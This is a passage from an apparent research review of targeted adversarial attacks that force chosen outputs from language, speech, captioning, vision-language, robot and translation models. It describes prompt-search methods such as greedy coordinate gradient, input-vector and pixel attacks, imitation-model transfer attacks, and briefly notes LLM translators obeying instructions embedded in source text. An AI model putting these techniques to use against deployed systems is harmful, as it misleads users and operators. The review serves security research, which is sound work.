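The measured capacity also depends heavily on how the attacker searches. For Pythia-1.4B, the number of tokens reconstructed exactly rose from 188 at the lowest learning rate (the setting that controls the size of the optimizer's steps) to 558 at the highest. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions raised the number for SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 to 957. This casts doubt on whether χ is a property of the model. Fort used the same learning rate for all his main experiments and stopped after 300 steps, whereas Tarasov and colleagues allowed up to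 10,000. A longer or better-tuned search would probably have found a lower resistance for some of his models, perhaps including Phi-1.

Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. One vector controlled 119 tokens in a version of Qwen3-8B with one layer, 180 with two layers, 304 with four and 625 with eight. The vocabulary and the length of the vectors were the same in all four versions, so Fort's formula could fit the results only if χ fell by a factor of five. Deeper networks seem better at turning a vector's contents into text.

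In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) found a case where the proportional rule does not hold. They made the model produce all the tokens at once, so it couldn't use earlier tokens to predict later ones. The model produced only one token from a single vector but hundreds from two properly arranged vectors. The larger Pythia models did no better than the smaller ones.

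### Perturbations of any size

None of these experiments limited how far the attacker could move a vector, so Fort's attacker could replace its contents completely. Attacks on images usually have to keep the change small, and a targeted attack on text should leave most of the sentence intact. In one of Fort's examples, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's vector made a model answer "turtle" to a simple addition problem, and changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem. The changes to the 25 numbers ranged in size from less than 0.1 to more than 8.

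Because the changes could be this large, κ doesn't measure how much of a model's output an attacker could control with a subtle change. Limiting the size of the changes would leave the attacker fewer usable bits per number, and the requirement of χ log₂ V bits per token might then be a much more serious obstacle.

Vectors found in this way can also disrupt the model's other behavior. Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector that stored the start of a multiple-choice question in front of the original question. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 62% to 41%, even though the full question was still in the input. On another test, which required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. An attacker who wanted to insert one false sentence into an otherwise normal conversation would need a more precise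 intervention.

Few attackers can edit a model's input vectors directly, but Fort points to two kinds of system where this may be possible. Some retrieval systems insert stored documents into a model as vectors instead of text, so whoever controls the document store controls those vectors. Models that accept images often convert them into vectors and process them alongside the word vectors, and an attacker can influence the image vectors by changing the pixels.

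## Language model experiments on which words a short prompt can force

Most people can change a language model's input only by typing, and they often control only part of the text it reads. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) fixed a passage and searched for short prompts that, when placed before it, would make the model produce a chosen token next. One experiment drew its targets from the whole vocabulary, making it one of the closest tests of the 2018 claim about "most possible target words".

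### Reachable words

Bhargava and colleagues take their terms from control theory, the study of how to steer a system into a desired state. An output is reachable from a fixed text $x_0$ if some prompt placed before $x_0$ makes the model produce that output. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output reachable with a prompt of at most $k$ tokens. For example, if the fixed text is "The capital of France is" and some prompt of up to ten tokens makes "lemon" the next word, then "lemon" is in the reachable set for $k = 10$, even if the prompt is gibberish.

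The definition assumes greedy decoding, so the target has to rank first. With random sampling, every token would be trivially reachable, because softmax gives each one a nonzero probability.

To summarize many cases at once, Bhargava and colleagues define k-ε controllability. Given a collection of pairs, each with a fixed text x₀ and a target y, a model is k-ε controllable on that collection if

$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \varepsilon$$

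For example, this holds with k = 10 and ε = 0.03 if prompts of up to ten tokens can force 97% of the targets. A successful search proves that a target is reachable, but a search can also miss a prompt that works, so the true share of unreachable targets may be lower than measured.

The search starts with one-token prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary. If none works, it keeps the token that makes the target most probable, tries every token in front of it, and then adds a third token the same way. For prompts of four, six, eight and ten tokens, it switches to greedy coordinate gradient, which starts from a random prompt. Each round uses gradients to pick 128 promising replacements for each token, tests 768 prompts that each contain one of these replacements, and passes the best prompt to the next round. After 34 rounds without success, the search moves on to the next length.

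### Three sets of target words

The experiments used three open models, Llama-7B, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B, whose names give the number of parameters in billions. The fixed texts were passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every target was a single token.

In the first set, the target was the token that came next in the article. This set had 5,000 pairs, or 500 for Falcon-40B, with passages of 8 to 32 tokens. For the second set, Bhargava and colleagues took 25 passages, or 10 for Falcon-40B, and used the model's 75 most likely next tokens for each passage as targets. The third set had 616 pairs, with targets drawn evenly across the range from the most likely token to the least likely. The table shows the share of targets that the search reached with at most ten prompt tokens.

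| Targets | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| 75 likeliest tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Drawn evenly by rank | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The high figures in the first row are not very surprising, since the model would often have ranked the true next token first, or nearly first, without any prompt. The last row is better evidence about typical words. It fits a literal reading of the 2018 claim, because the search failed for slightly more than half of the vocabulary. But Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so a 46% success rate means that short prompts could force about 30,000 different tokens after a typical passage. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large vocabulary makes most words very difficult to force.

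Among the targets the search reached, a target's initial rank hardly predicted the length of the prompt. Some of the model's least likely tokens became its top prediction with four prompt tokens or fewer. The target's surprisal was also a poor predictor, although targets that were already likely never needed the longest prompts. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that reachability depends on far more than how likely a token was beforehand.

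This conclusion is limited because the comparison of prompt lengths leaves out the 330 targets that the search never reached, and a low rank may have mattered most for those. Likelihood clearly matters across the table, since Falcon-7B's rate falls from 89% for the 75 most likely tokens to 46% for tokens of any rank. The evenly drawn targets also provide almost no evidence about the top of the ranking, where Ebrahimi and colleagues found their tenfold drop between rank 2 and rank 100. Of 616 targets drawn evenly from 65,000 ranks, we would expect only about one to be in the top 100. The results are compatible with a steep rise in difficulty over the first hundred or so ranks and little change after that.

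Llama's vocabulary is roughly half the size of Falcon's, but the results in the table don't show an effect of vocabulary size. Llama-7B was easier to steer than Falcon-7B toward the true next token and harder to steer toward the 75 most likely tokens. On those 75 tokens, the two Falcon models differ by almost as much as Falcon-7B and Llama-7B do. Bhargava and colleagues warn that differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, make such comparisons difficult. One reason is that the prompt limit is set in tokens, and ten tokens from a larger vocabulary usually hold more text.

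### Why the search missed half the random targets

Either no ten-token prompt could force the missing targets, or some could and the search didn't find them. The experiment can distinguish these explanations only for one-token prompts, because the search tested all of them. With a vocabulary of 65,000, there are about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts. The search tested about 26,000 candidates at that length, and perhaps 300,000 over all lengths.

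Weak searches have already given misleading results for image classifiers and translators, so search failure is a plausible explanation for many of the misses. Fort's token-replacement attack, which used a different model and search, had to replace about 12 tokens to force one random token half the time. The similarity to the Falcon result might reflect a real difficulty in forcing an unlikely token. It might also reflect a weakness shared by the two searches, since both changed one token at a time.

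Longer prompts would probably have reached more targets. On the first two sets, each additional prompt token reduced the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this pattern continues beyond ten tokens.

The targets may also have been unusually hard to force. A token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary is often a fragment of a rare or foreign word. A model is unlikely to put such a fragment after a complete English phrase, and ten tokens in front of the passage may not be enough to change that.

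### Tokens that models almost never output

Some tokens are difficult to force because they rarely or never appear in the model's training data. The vocabulary can include such tokens because developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. Land and Bartolo (2024) call these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. One example from GPT-2's vocabulary is "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

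Training affects the output vectors of these tokens even though the tokens never appear. Each training step lowers the logits of every token that was not the right answer, so tokens that are never right are pushed down every time. Their output vectors therefore end up pointing in a similar direction, and the model can give them all very low logits. Land and Bartolo use this similarity to find suspicious tokens. For models that store separate input vectors, they look for unusually short ones instead, because training hardly changes the input vector of a token that never appears in the input.

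They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that lead a model to repeat a normal token with high probability. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% for every prompt.

| Model | Vocabulary | Under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
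| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |

Vocabulary size is a poor predictor of how many under-trained tokens a model has. Command R+ and Gemma 2B have vocabularies of almost the same size, but Gemma has about 40 times as many under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but OLMo has 18 times as many. Land and Bartolo think GPT-NeoX's count is low partly because the model was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer.

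Under-trained tokens can't account for most of Bhargava and colleagues' failures. These tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo didn't test Falcon, but at that share the 616 random targets would include at most about six such tokens, and the search failed on 330 targets. Land and Bartolo also didn't show that these tokens are impossible to force. They tried a few fixed prompts, and a search might find one that works. Proving that no prompt can work would require a stronger test, such as the geometric one that Grivas and colleagues applied to output layers.

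### A limit for a single attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also derive a condition under which no short prompt can produce a given result, but only for self-attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Its output at each position is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, so some of it comes from the prompt and some from the fixed text.

Take the output that the layer would produce at position i from the fixed text alone, and keep only the component at right angles to the output the attacker wants. Call this component $y_i^{\perp}$. The prompt has to cancel it, and each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount. The desired output is therefore unreachable with k prompt tokens if, at any position i,

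$$\lVert y_i^{\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i$$

The number γᵢ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. For instance, if the unwanted component has length 6 and γᵢ is 0.5, the condition rules out every prompt shorter than 12 tokens. A longer prompt may still fail, since the condition can only show that an output is unreachable. The condition doesn't include vocabulary size.

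The condition can't explain the unreached half of Falcon's vocabulary. A full model has many layers, and it has components that the theorem leaves out, such as residual connections. The theorem also rules out only one exact set of output vectors at a time, not a word's whole decision region. γᵢ contains an exponential of the largest attention score the weights would allow, so it can be so large that the condition rules out little in practice.

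It is still unclear how far these results extend to longer outputs. In their review *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) restate the same condition for a single layer. They list limited control over several tokens and partial reachability among the weaknesses of prompting. They also pose the same six open questions as Bhargava and colleagues (2023), including how to steer a model that writes out intermediate reasoning.

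### Whether every output has an input

If the attacker can choose the input vectors freely, however, some choice will make a common transformer produce any given set of output vectors. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves this property, called surjectivity. It holds for almost any values of the weights, so training doesn't affect it.

The proof relies on a common design in which each layer rescales its input x to a limited size, computes a correction from the rescaled version, and adds the correction to the original x. However large x is, the correction stays within fixed limits. Suppose x is a single number, the correction is always between −3 and 3, and the attacker wants an output of 10. An input of 7 gives at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. Because the output changes smoothly with the input, some input between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10.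 For vectors, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this last step. If every layer can produce every output, so can a stack of layers.

To force a token, the attacker can aim for a very long final vector in the direction of that token's output vector. This works for any token whose output vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's output vector. Adding words to the vocabulary can't prevent this unless a new word breaks that condition.

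Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result on GPT-2 by finding input vectors that produced sentences of up to 37 words from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model can't have seen in training. But they chose one input vector for each output position and read all the outputs directly, so the model never had to continue from its own output.

The guarantee disappears when a transformer receives its first output vector as its next input. Jiang and Haghtalab show that the second output vector can then differ from the first only by a limited amount, so some pairs of vectors are impossible. This doesn't imply that any pair of words is impossible, because a real language model turns its output into a token before continuing, and many different vectors lead to the same token.

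The theorem doesn't directly apply to typed prompts either, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out. The proof needs inputs that can vary smoothly, but a prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens, and the required vectors may be much longer than those or otherwise very unusual. The number of possible prompts also limits what they can force. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one continuation, so the 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens can produce at most 10⁴⁸ of the 10⁹⁶ possible texts of twenty tokens. Nearly all twenty-token texts, most of them gibberish, therefore have no ten-token prompt that produces them. This limit doesn't rule out forcing any single word, because there are vastly more prompts than words.

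### When forcing a word is an attack

Forcing a word is usually easy when the input is unrestricted. A chatbot that follows instructions will answer "lemon" if a user asks it to say "lemon", whether its vocabulary has 1,000 words or 250,000. Even models that weren't trained to follow instructions tend to continue a repeated pattern. When Land and Bartolo ran their repetition prompts on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, only 191 of 49,575 tokens stayed below 1% probability, though a token above 1% isn't necessarily the most likely one.

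A model that repeats a word on request has made no mistake, so such cases resemble the invalid examples in translation. Jiang and Haghtalab note that a function that returns its input is also surjective. A program that copies whatever a user types can produce any text, but getting it to do so would not count as a successful attack.

Forcing a word becomes difficult, and counts as an attack, when the input is limited. In the translation experiments, the attacker had to keep most of the source sentence. Bhargava and colleagues limited the prompt to ten tokens and placed a fixed passage between the prompt and the target word. The passage matters because a request to say "lemon" may have little effect once the model is in the middle of a sentence about a battle. But the prompt did not have to be readable and could contain the target word, so the 46% success rate probably includes some cases in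 which the model repeated a word from the prompt. Excluding the target and its close synonyms from the prompt would show how many of the roughly 30,000 reachable tokens an attacker could force without naming them.

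## Speech and image captioning experiments with continuous inputs

An attacker can change the input to a speech recognizer or image captioner by tiny amounts instead of swapping words. In white-box tests, attackers could usually force these models to output a whole target sentence by adding faint noise, whether the model chose from 28 symbols or from thousands.

### A recognizer that spells out words

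Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recognizer that divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it assigns a probability to each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, a space and a blank. To get the text, it merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "hello".

Many frame sequences produce the same phrase, so the probability of a target phrase t is a sum over all of them:

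$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to t}\; \prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

Here π is a frame sequence that reduces to t, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of the symbol π has at frame i. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in both "a" has probability 0.5 and the blank "-" has probability 0.3. The sequences "aa", "a-" and "-a" all reduce to the text "a", so the text's probability is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.55.

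The attack adds a perturbation δ to the recording and minimizes

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 - c \,\log P(t \mid x + \delta)$$

where c sets the importance of reaching the target relative to keeping the noise small. There is also a cap on the loudness of δ. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the cap and searches again, until it can't find a quieter solution.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong transcriptions at random as targets for each. They counted only an exact match as a success, and the attack reached every target. The average distortion was −31 decibels (dB), which means that the peak amplitude of the noise was about 1/35 of the recording's.

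Specifying a phrase of 30 letters and spaces takes about 143 bits, roughly the same as specifying nine tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Exact-match attacks evidently succeeded here despite the "almost infinite" number of possible texts.

Longer targets needed more noise, about 0.1 dB per extra character. Decibels are logarithmic, so each extra character raises the noise amplitude by roughly 1.2%, and 60 extra characters double it. The attack worked even at 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, but the average distortion rose to −18 dB. Longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because the attacker can silence sounds that don't fit the target. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing took less than −45 dB of distortion.

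Weak attacks were misleading here too. FGSM could cause errors in the transcription but wasn't effective at producing a chosen phrase.

### Recognizers with larger vocabularies

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, a speech recognizer with an encoder and a decoder like those of a machine translation model. Each of the 1,000 attacks targeted a real sentence about as long as the original, and all of them produced an exact match. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

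Qin and colleagues also hid the noise in frequencies masked by louder sounds in the recording. When listeners heard one clip at a time, 23% thought the altered clips contained noise, compared with 19% for the originals. All of these attacks failed in simulated rooms with echoes. A version designed for such rooms succeeded 63% of the time, but every listener could hear the noise.

Olivier and Raj (2022) provide the closest comparison of small and large vocabularies in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They ran the same attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's, on seven recognizers, some of which output 31 characters and others 5,000 subwords. Later that year, in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, they tested a modified version of the attack on Whisper, OpenAI's family of recognizers with vocabularies of about 50,000 subwords.

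The last column of the table gives the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the overall strength of the recording with that of the noise. A higher ratio means the noise is quieter and the attack is therefore easier. Carlini and Wagner compared only the loudest points, so their figures are on a different scale.

| Recognizer | Output vocabulary | Success | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
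| wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 31 characters | 100% | 32–35 dB |
| LSTM, encoder and decoder | 5,000 subwords | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, encoder only | 5,000 subwords | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 5,000 subwords | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, encoder only | 5,000 subwords | 100% | 40 dB |
| Whisper, four English-only models | about 50,000 subwords | 76–100% | 39–41 dB |
| Whisper, five multilingual models | about 50,000 subwords | 53–82% | 27–37 dB |

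Olivier and Raj don't say explicitly which of the seven recognizers output characters, but by elimination the wav2vec 2.0 models seem to. If so, the Transformers with 5,000 subwords were slightly easier to attack than the character models, although their vocabulary is about 160 times as large. The type of network made a much bigger difference. The two encoder-decoder recognizers share a vocabulary, but the attack needed noise 23 dB louder (about 14 times the amplitude) on the LSTM than on the Transformer, and it still succeeded less often.

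The Whisper results are harder to interpret. Attacks on the English-only models needed the quietest noise in the table, while the multilingual models were clearly harder to attack even though their vocabulary is about the same size. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make a model more robust. But they tested only 17 recordings per model and used a single target sentence, a command to open a web page. The lowest success rate, 53%, is nine successes out of 17, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 77%. They also write that they counted only attacks with a ratio above 30 dB, which can't be right for the two largest multilingual models, since their averages are below that.

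The unmodified attack had trouble with Whisper because the first token was especially hard to force, so Olivier and Raj counted that token's loss twice. Tarasov and colleagues found a similar problem at the start of the text when they controlled a language model through its input vectors.

More recent attacks on Whisper often have very short targets. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a short sound that makes the model output an empty transcript when an attacker plays it before many different recordings. The attacker has to force only one token, the marker that ends the text, but the same sound has to work on recordings the attacker hasn't heard. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) reports that a less audible sound has a similar effect on the smaller models. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) uses short spoken commands, such as "turn off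 the light", as targets for several Whisper models, without access to the models' parameters.

### Forcing a caption onto an image

Chen and colleagues tested their attack, Show-and-Fool, on the Show-and-Tell captioning model with 1,000 images. When the target is a whole caption, the loss adds up the gap in score between the target word and the highest-scoring other word at every position. When the target is a set of keywords, the loss uses the smallest gap at any position, as Seq2Sick does. The table gives the average size of the change to the image in successful attacks, converted to pixel values between 0 and 1.

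| Target | Success | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 0.79 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 1.18 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 1.31 |
| Whole caption, exact match | 95.8% | 1.11 |

These distances are close to those for ordinary classifiers. Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack needed an average change of 0.96 to make an ImageNet classifier, built on the same type of image network as Show-and-Tell, choose a random class out of 1,000. Forcing an entire caption took a change only about 15% larger. That comparison is rough because the photographs and searches differed, but the "almost infinite" set of captions didn't make the necessary change enormous.

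Chen and colleagues conclude that captioning models are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, partly because attacks on the image network alone rarely had the intended effect on the captions. Two such attacks always fooled the classifier, but only 22% and 35% of the altered images produced a caption with a related word. That comparison mostly shows that an attacker should optimize for the output they want, which Chen and colleagues did with a success rate above 95%.

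The choice of targets probably helped. Each target caption was one that Show-and-Tell had written for another image, so the model could certainly produce it. He and Glass found a similar advantage for replies that a chatbot had already given to other inputs. Each set of keywords, such as "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", also came from a single caption, so the words fit together easily. Seq2Sick's keywords were random, and its success rate in summarization fell below 50% with three of them. Pixels are easier to adjust than words, but the better-matched keywords may also explain part of the difference.

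Forcing a whole caption required a smaller change to the image than forcing two or three keywords, even though a whole caption prescribes every word. This is probably because the attacker knows the full sentence in advance and can calculate each word's score as if the earlier words were already correct. In the keyword attack, the rest of the sentence is unknown, so the method has to generate a new caption every five steps and adjust to it.

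### Vision-language models

Newer models take an image with a question or instruction and write an answer. As Fort pointed out, changing the pixels can give an attacker indirect control over some of the language model's input vectors.

*AdPO* (2025) reports attacks that made LLaVA 1.5, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, output one of five fixed strings. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps. An attack counted as successful if the string appeared anywhere in the answer, and the attacks succeeded on all 20 images tested for each string. Versions with a more robust image encoder resisted better. Changing the encoder doesn't change the language model's vocabulary, so vocabulary size can't explain that improvement.

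The prompt also affects how often an attack succeeds. In one set of results for the Flamingo model in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), the attack produced its target text 96% of the time when the prompt was a specific question about the image, but 39% of the time when it asked for a caption. The model's vocabulary was the same in both cases. A short answer may be a more natural reply to a question than to a request for a caption. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) also reports success rates above 90%, and suggests that the model's expectations about language may explain why some answers are harder to force.

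Some recent attacks target a meaning instead of a fixed string. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the attacker tries to make a model describe one image as another, such as a tank as an ambulance. With randomly paired images, the success rate against Granite-Vision exceeded 45% at larger perturbation sizes. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) asks the model several separate questions about the altered image and uses another language model to judge the answers. Many different answers can count as successes in these studies, so their success rates aren't comparable with exact-match results.

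### Robots that choose from a few hundred actions

Some models that control robots also output tokens, which represent movements. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes a common design that divides each direction of movement or rotation into 256 steps, called bins. If small vocabularies make targeted attacks easy, these models should be among the easiest to attack.

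Attack results on robot models vary too much to support a clear effect of vocabulary size. *AttackVLA* (2025) compares attacks that try to make a robot stand still. The best one, *FreezeVLA* (2025), alters the camera image so that the model outputs a stop token whatever its instructions. It succeeded 95% of the time on OpenVLA, which encodes movements as simple bins, 73% on SpatialVLA, and 60% on a model that encodes them in a more elaborate way. A standard PGD attack on OpenVLA succeeded only 17% of the time, even though the set of possible actions was the same.

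A count of bins may also understate the number of options, because the robot models are built on language models and have tokens outside the 256 movement bins, such as a stop token. Hitting the exact target also matters less for movements than for words, because a neighboring bin produces almost the same motion. Some robot models output continuous movements instead of tokens. *UniTexture* (2026) adapts its targeted attack to one such model by pushing one number toward a value the attacker chose.

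### What the comparison can't isolate

The table below collects the main white-box results, for sound and images.

| Model | Input | Output vocabulary | Success rule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | sound | 28 symbols | exact match | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | sound | 31 characters | exact match | 100% |
| OpenVLA | image | 256 bins per direction, plus other tokens | robot stands still | 95% |
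| Transformer recognizers | sound | 5,000 subwords | exact match | 100% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | image | 32,000 tokens | string appears | 100% |
| Whisper | sound | about 50,000 subwords | exact match | 53–100% |
| Show-and-Tell | image | whole words, number not reported | exact match | 96% |

Success rates don't fall steadily as vocabularies grow, but the rows differ in too many other ways to rule out a modest effect. When most attacks succeed, the amount of noise is more informative than the success rate, but the studies limit and measure noise differently. The Whisper search took 2,000 steps per recording, while Olivier and Raj had used 5,000 for the other recognizers. Training also matters; *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that adding noise to the training data made some recognizers harder to attack.

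Which type of speech recognizer is most vulnerable depends on the attack. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) looked for a single perturbation that would make a recognizer transcribe any recording as a short phrase such as "thank you". Recognizers with an encoder and a decoder were the most vulnerable of the three types they tested. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, where each recording got its own perturbation, encoder-decoder recognizers were harder to attack than those with only an encoder.

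As in translation, the same target also takes fewer tokens in a larger vocabulary. If subwords average four characters, a 30-character phrase takes about 98 bits with a vocabulary of 5,000, compared with 143 bits when a model outputs one character at a time. The larger vocabulary could therefore even make the phrase slightly easier to force.

### When the noise must fool a second recognizer

One experiment varied vocabulary size on purpose, but it measured transfer, whether an attack designed on one model also works on another. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) trained five copies of a small recognizer on the spoken numbers one to nine. Attacks that made one copy output a chosen number worked on another 42% of the time. When they retrained the recognizers on 30 words, the rate fell to 19%.

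This is some of the best evidence that having more possible outputs makes a targeted attack harder, at least when the attacker can't inspect the model. However, the recognizers chose a character for each frame, so the experiment changed the number of words they had learned more than the number of options at each step. With 30 words, the copies also agreed less often on ordinary recordings, 87% of the time instead of 92%, though Abdullah and colleagues consider that difference too small to explain the whole drop.

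Output length had a larger effect. For sequences of four numbers, transfer fell to 4%, roughly what one would expect if each number transferred independently 42% of the time (0.42⁴ ≈ 3%). When the recognizer instead assigned a single label to the whole recording, transfer rose to 99%.

The target's rank among the model's likely transcriptions also affected how often attacks transferred. In a test in *SoK* (2020), a review of attacks on speech systems, quiet attacks transferred 6.5% of the time when the target was the model's second most likely transcription and 3.0% when it was the third. With louder noise, the rates were 40% and 31%.

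Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks did not transfer at all on DeepSpeech, but some newer recognizers are more vulnerable. Olivier and Raj found partial transfer between versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabeled speech before it learns to transcribe. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted attacks transfer between other recognizers trained this way. The source and target models probably still have to be similar for an attack to transfer. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), even untargeted noise designed for recognizers that label each frame, as DeepSpeech does, was ineffective against recognizers that generate text with a decoder.

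## Tests on deployed translators and on language models used as translators

Anyone can send text to a commercial translation service, but only the provider can see the model's probabilities or compute gradients. An attacker can instead design an attack on a stand-in model and hope it transfers to the service, as in the speech experiments. In a 2020 test on three commercial translators, attacks meant to replace a chosen word succeeded less than one time in five, while attacks meant only to ruin a translation or cut it short succeeded much more often. Since then, some translation services have switched to general-purpose language models, which can fail in a simpler way, by obeying instructions in the text they should translate.

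### Copying a translator to attack it

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked the April 2020 versions of Google's, Bing's and Systran's English-to-German services without knowing their architectures or training data. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a Transformer on its translations, at an estimated cost of as little as $10 for the data. On a standard news test, the copies scored at most half a BLEU point below the originals.

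They then ran white-box attacks on the copies. One attack tried to replace a German word in the translation with its antonym at the same position. It could not insert the antonym or its synonyms into the source, which should exclude many of the invalid examples that Wu and colleagues found among Seq2Sick's successes. Another attack, "malicious nonsense", started from a sentence that already had the desired translation and replaced as many tokens as possible without changing the copy's output. The result is English gibberish that the copy translates into an ordinary German sentence.

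Wallace and colleagues tried both attacks on 200 sentences. The last column counts an attack that failed on the copy as a failure.

| Service | Attack | Success on the copy | Share of those that transferred | Success on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | antonym | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | antonym | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | antonym | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Google | nonsense | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
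| Bing | nonsense | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Systran | nonsense | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

Antonyms are probably easier targets than most words. An antonym usually fits the same sentence grammatically, so the model may already assign it a fairly high probability. We can't check this for the real services, which returned only text and kept their vocabularies secret. The results measure how well attacks work on real systems with their actual decoding methods, but we can't separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of the target's rank.

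Untargeted attacks transferred much more readily. Wallace and colleagues found a seven-token phrase that spoiled Systran's translations when added to the end of a sentence. The new translations had a BLEU score of 5 out of 100 against its translations of the original sentences, compared with about 60 when seven random tokens were added instead. A different phrase made Bing omit that phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

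The attacks therefore made Bing drop text far more often than they made it produce a chosen antonym. Vocabulary size is unlikely to explain the difference, since both attacks targeted the same service. To make a translator drop text, as with the sound that silences Whisper, the attacker mainly has to force the end-of-text marker, which is already likely at the end of a sentence.

*TransFool* also reports that untargeted attacks transfer to unknown translators, even when the attacks are built on a stand-in model that translates into a different language. The difference in output language doesn't matter here because an untargeted attack only has to produce a bad translation. Such a stand-in would presumably be much less useful to an attacker who wants a particular German word.

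Attacks also transfer less often when the stand-in is less similar to the target. When Wallace and colleagues designed attacks on a translator trained on public data instead of a copy, 8.8% transferred to Google, about half as many as with the copy. They proposed a defense in which the provider returns slightly different translations, chosen to mislead anyone training a copy. In a simulation with their own models, the defense reduced the transfer of nonsense attacks from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, depending on its strength. Hiding the model can't prevent transfer entirely, since 11.5% of these attacks transferred even between two translators trained on separate halves of a dataset.

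### Serious mistranslations without an attacker

In one example from Wallace and colleagues, changing a single token in a plea for help made Google's translator turn a temperature of about 39 °C into 22 °C. Errors this serious also happen by accident. In 2019, Google drew criticism after its translator turned "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China.

Ebrahimi and colleagues recall a mistranslation of "good morning" from October 2017, when a Palestinian worker posted the greeting on Facebook with a picture of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a Haaretz report that Facebook's translator rendered the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. According to Inquirer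 Technology's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), they confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested and then released a man suspected of incitement. The case is evidence that one wrong phrase can do real harm, but not that an attacker could have produced that phrase on purpose.

### Making a translator leave out a sentence

Bing's omissions came from a conspicuous string of unrelated tokens, but the *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* causes omissions with one natural-looking word. The attacker starts with an ordinary sentence and a second sentence to hide from readers of the translation, then searches for a word to put between them that makes the translator omit the second. A language model helps choose a word that keeps the whole text fluent.

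The attack succeeds if the new translation is within five token edits of the translation of the first sentence alone. The attacker chooses this outcome, but a great many outputs satisfy it. With a 27-token original translation and a vocabulary of 50,000, replacing five tokens already allows more than 10²⁸ variants. The model also produces the intended output when given only the first sentence, so most of its tokens should be easy to force.

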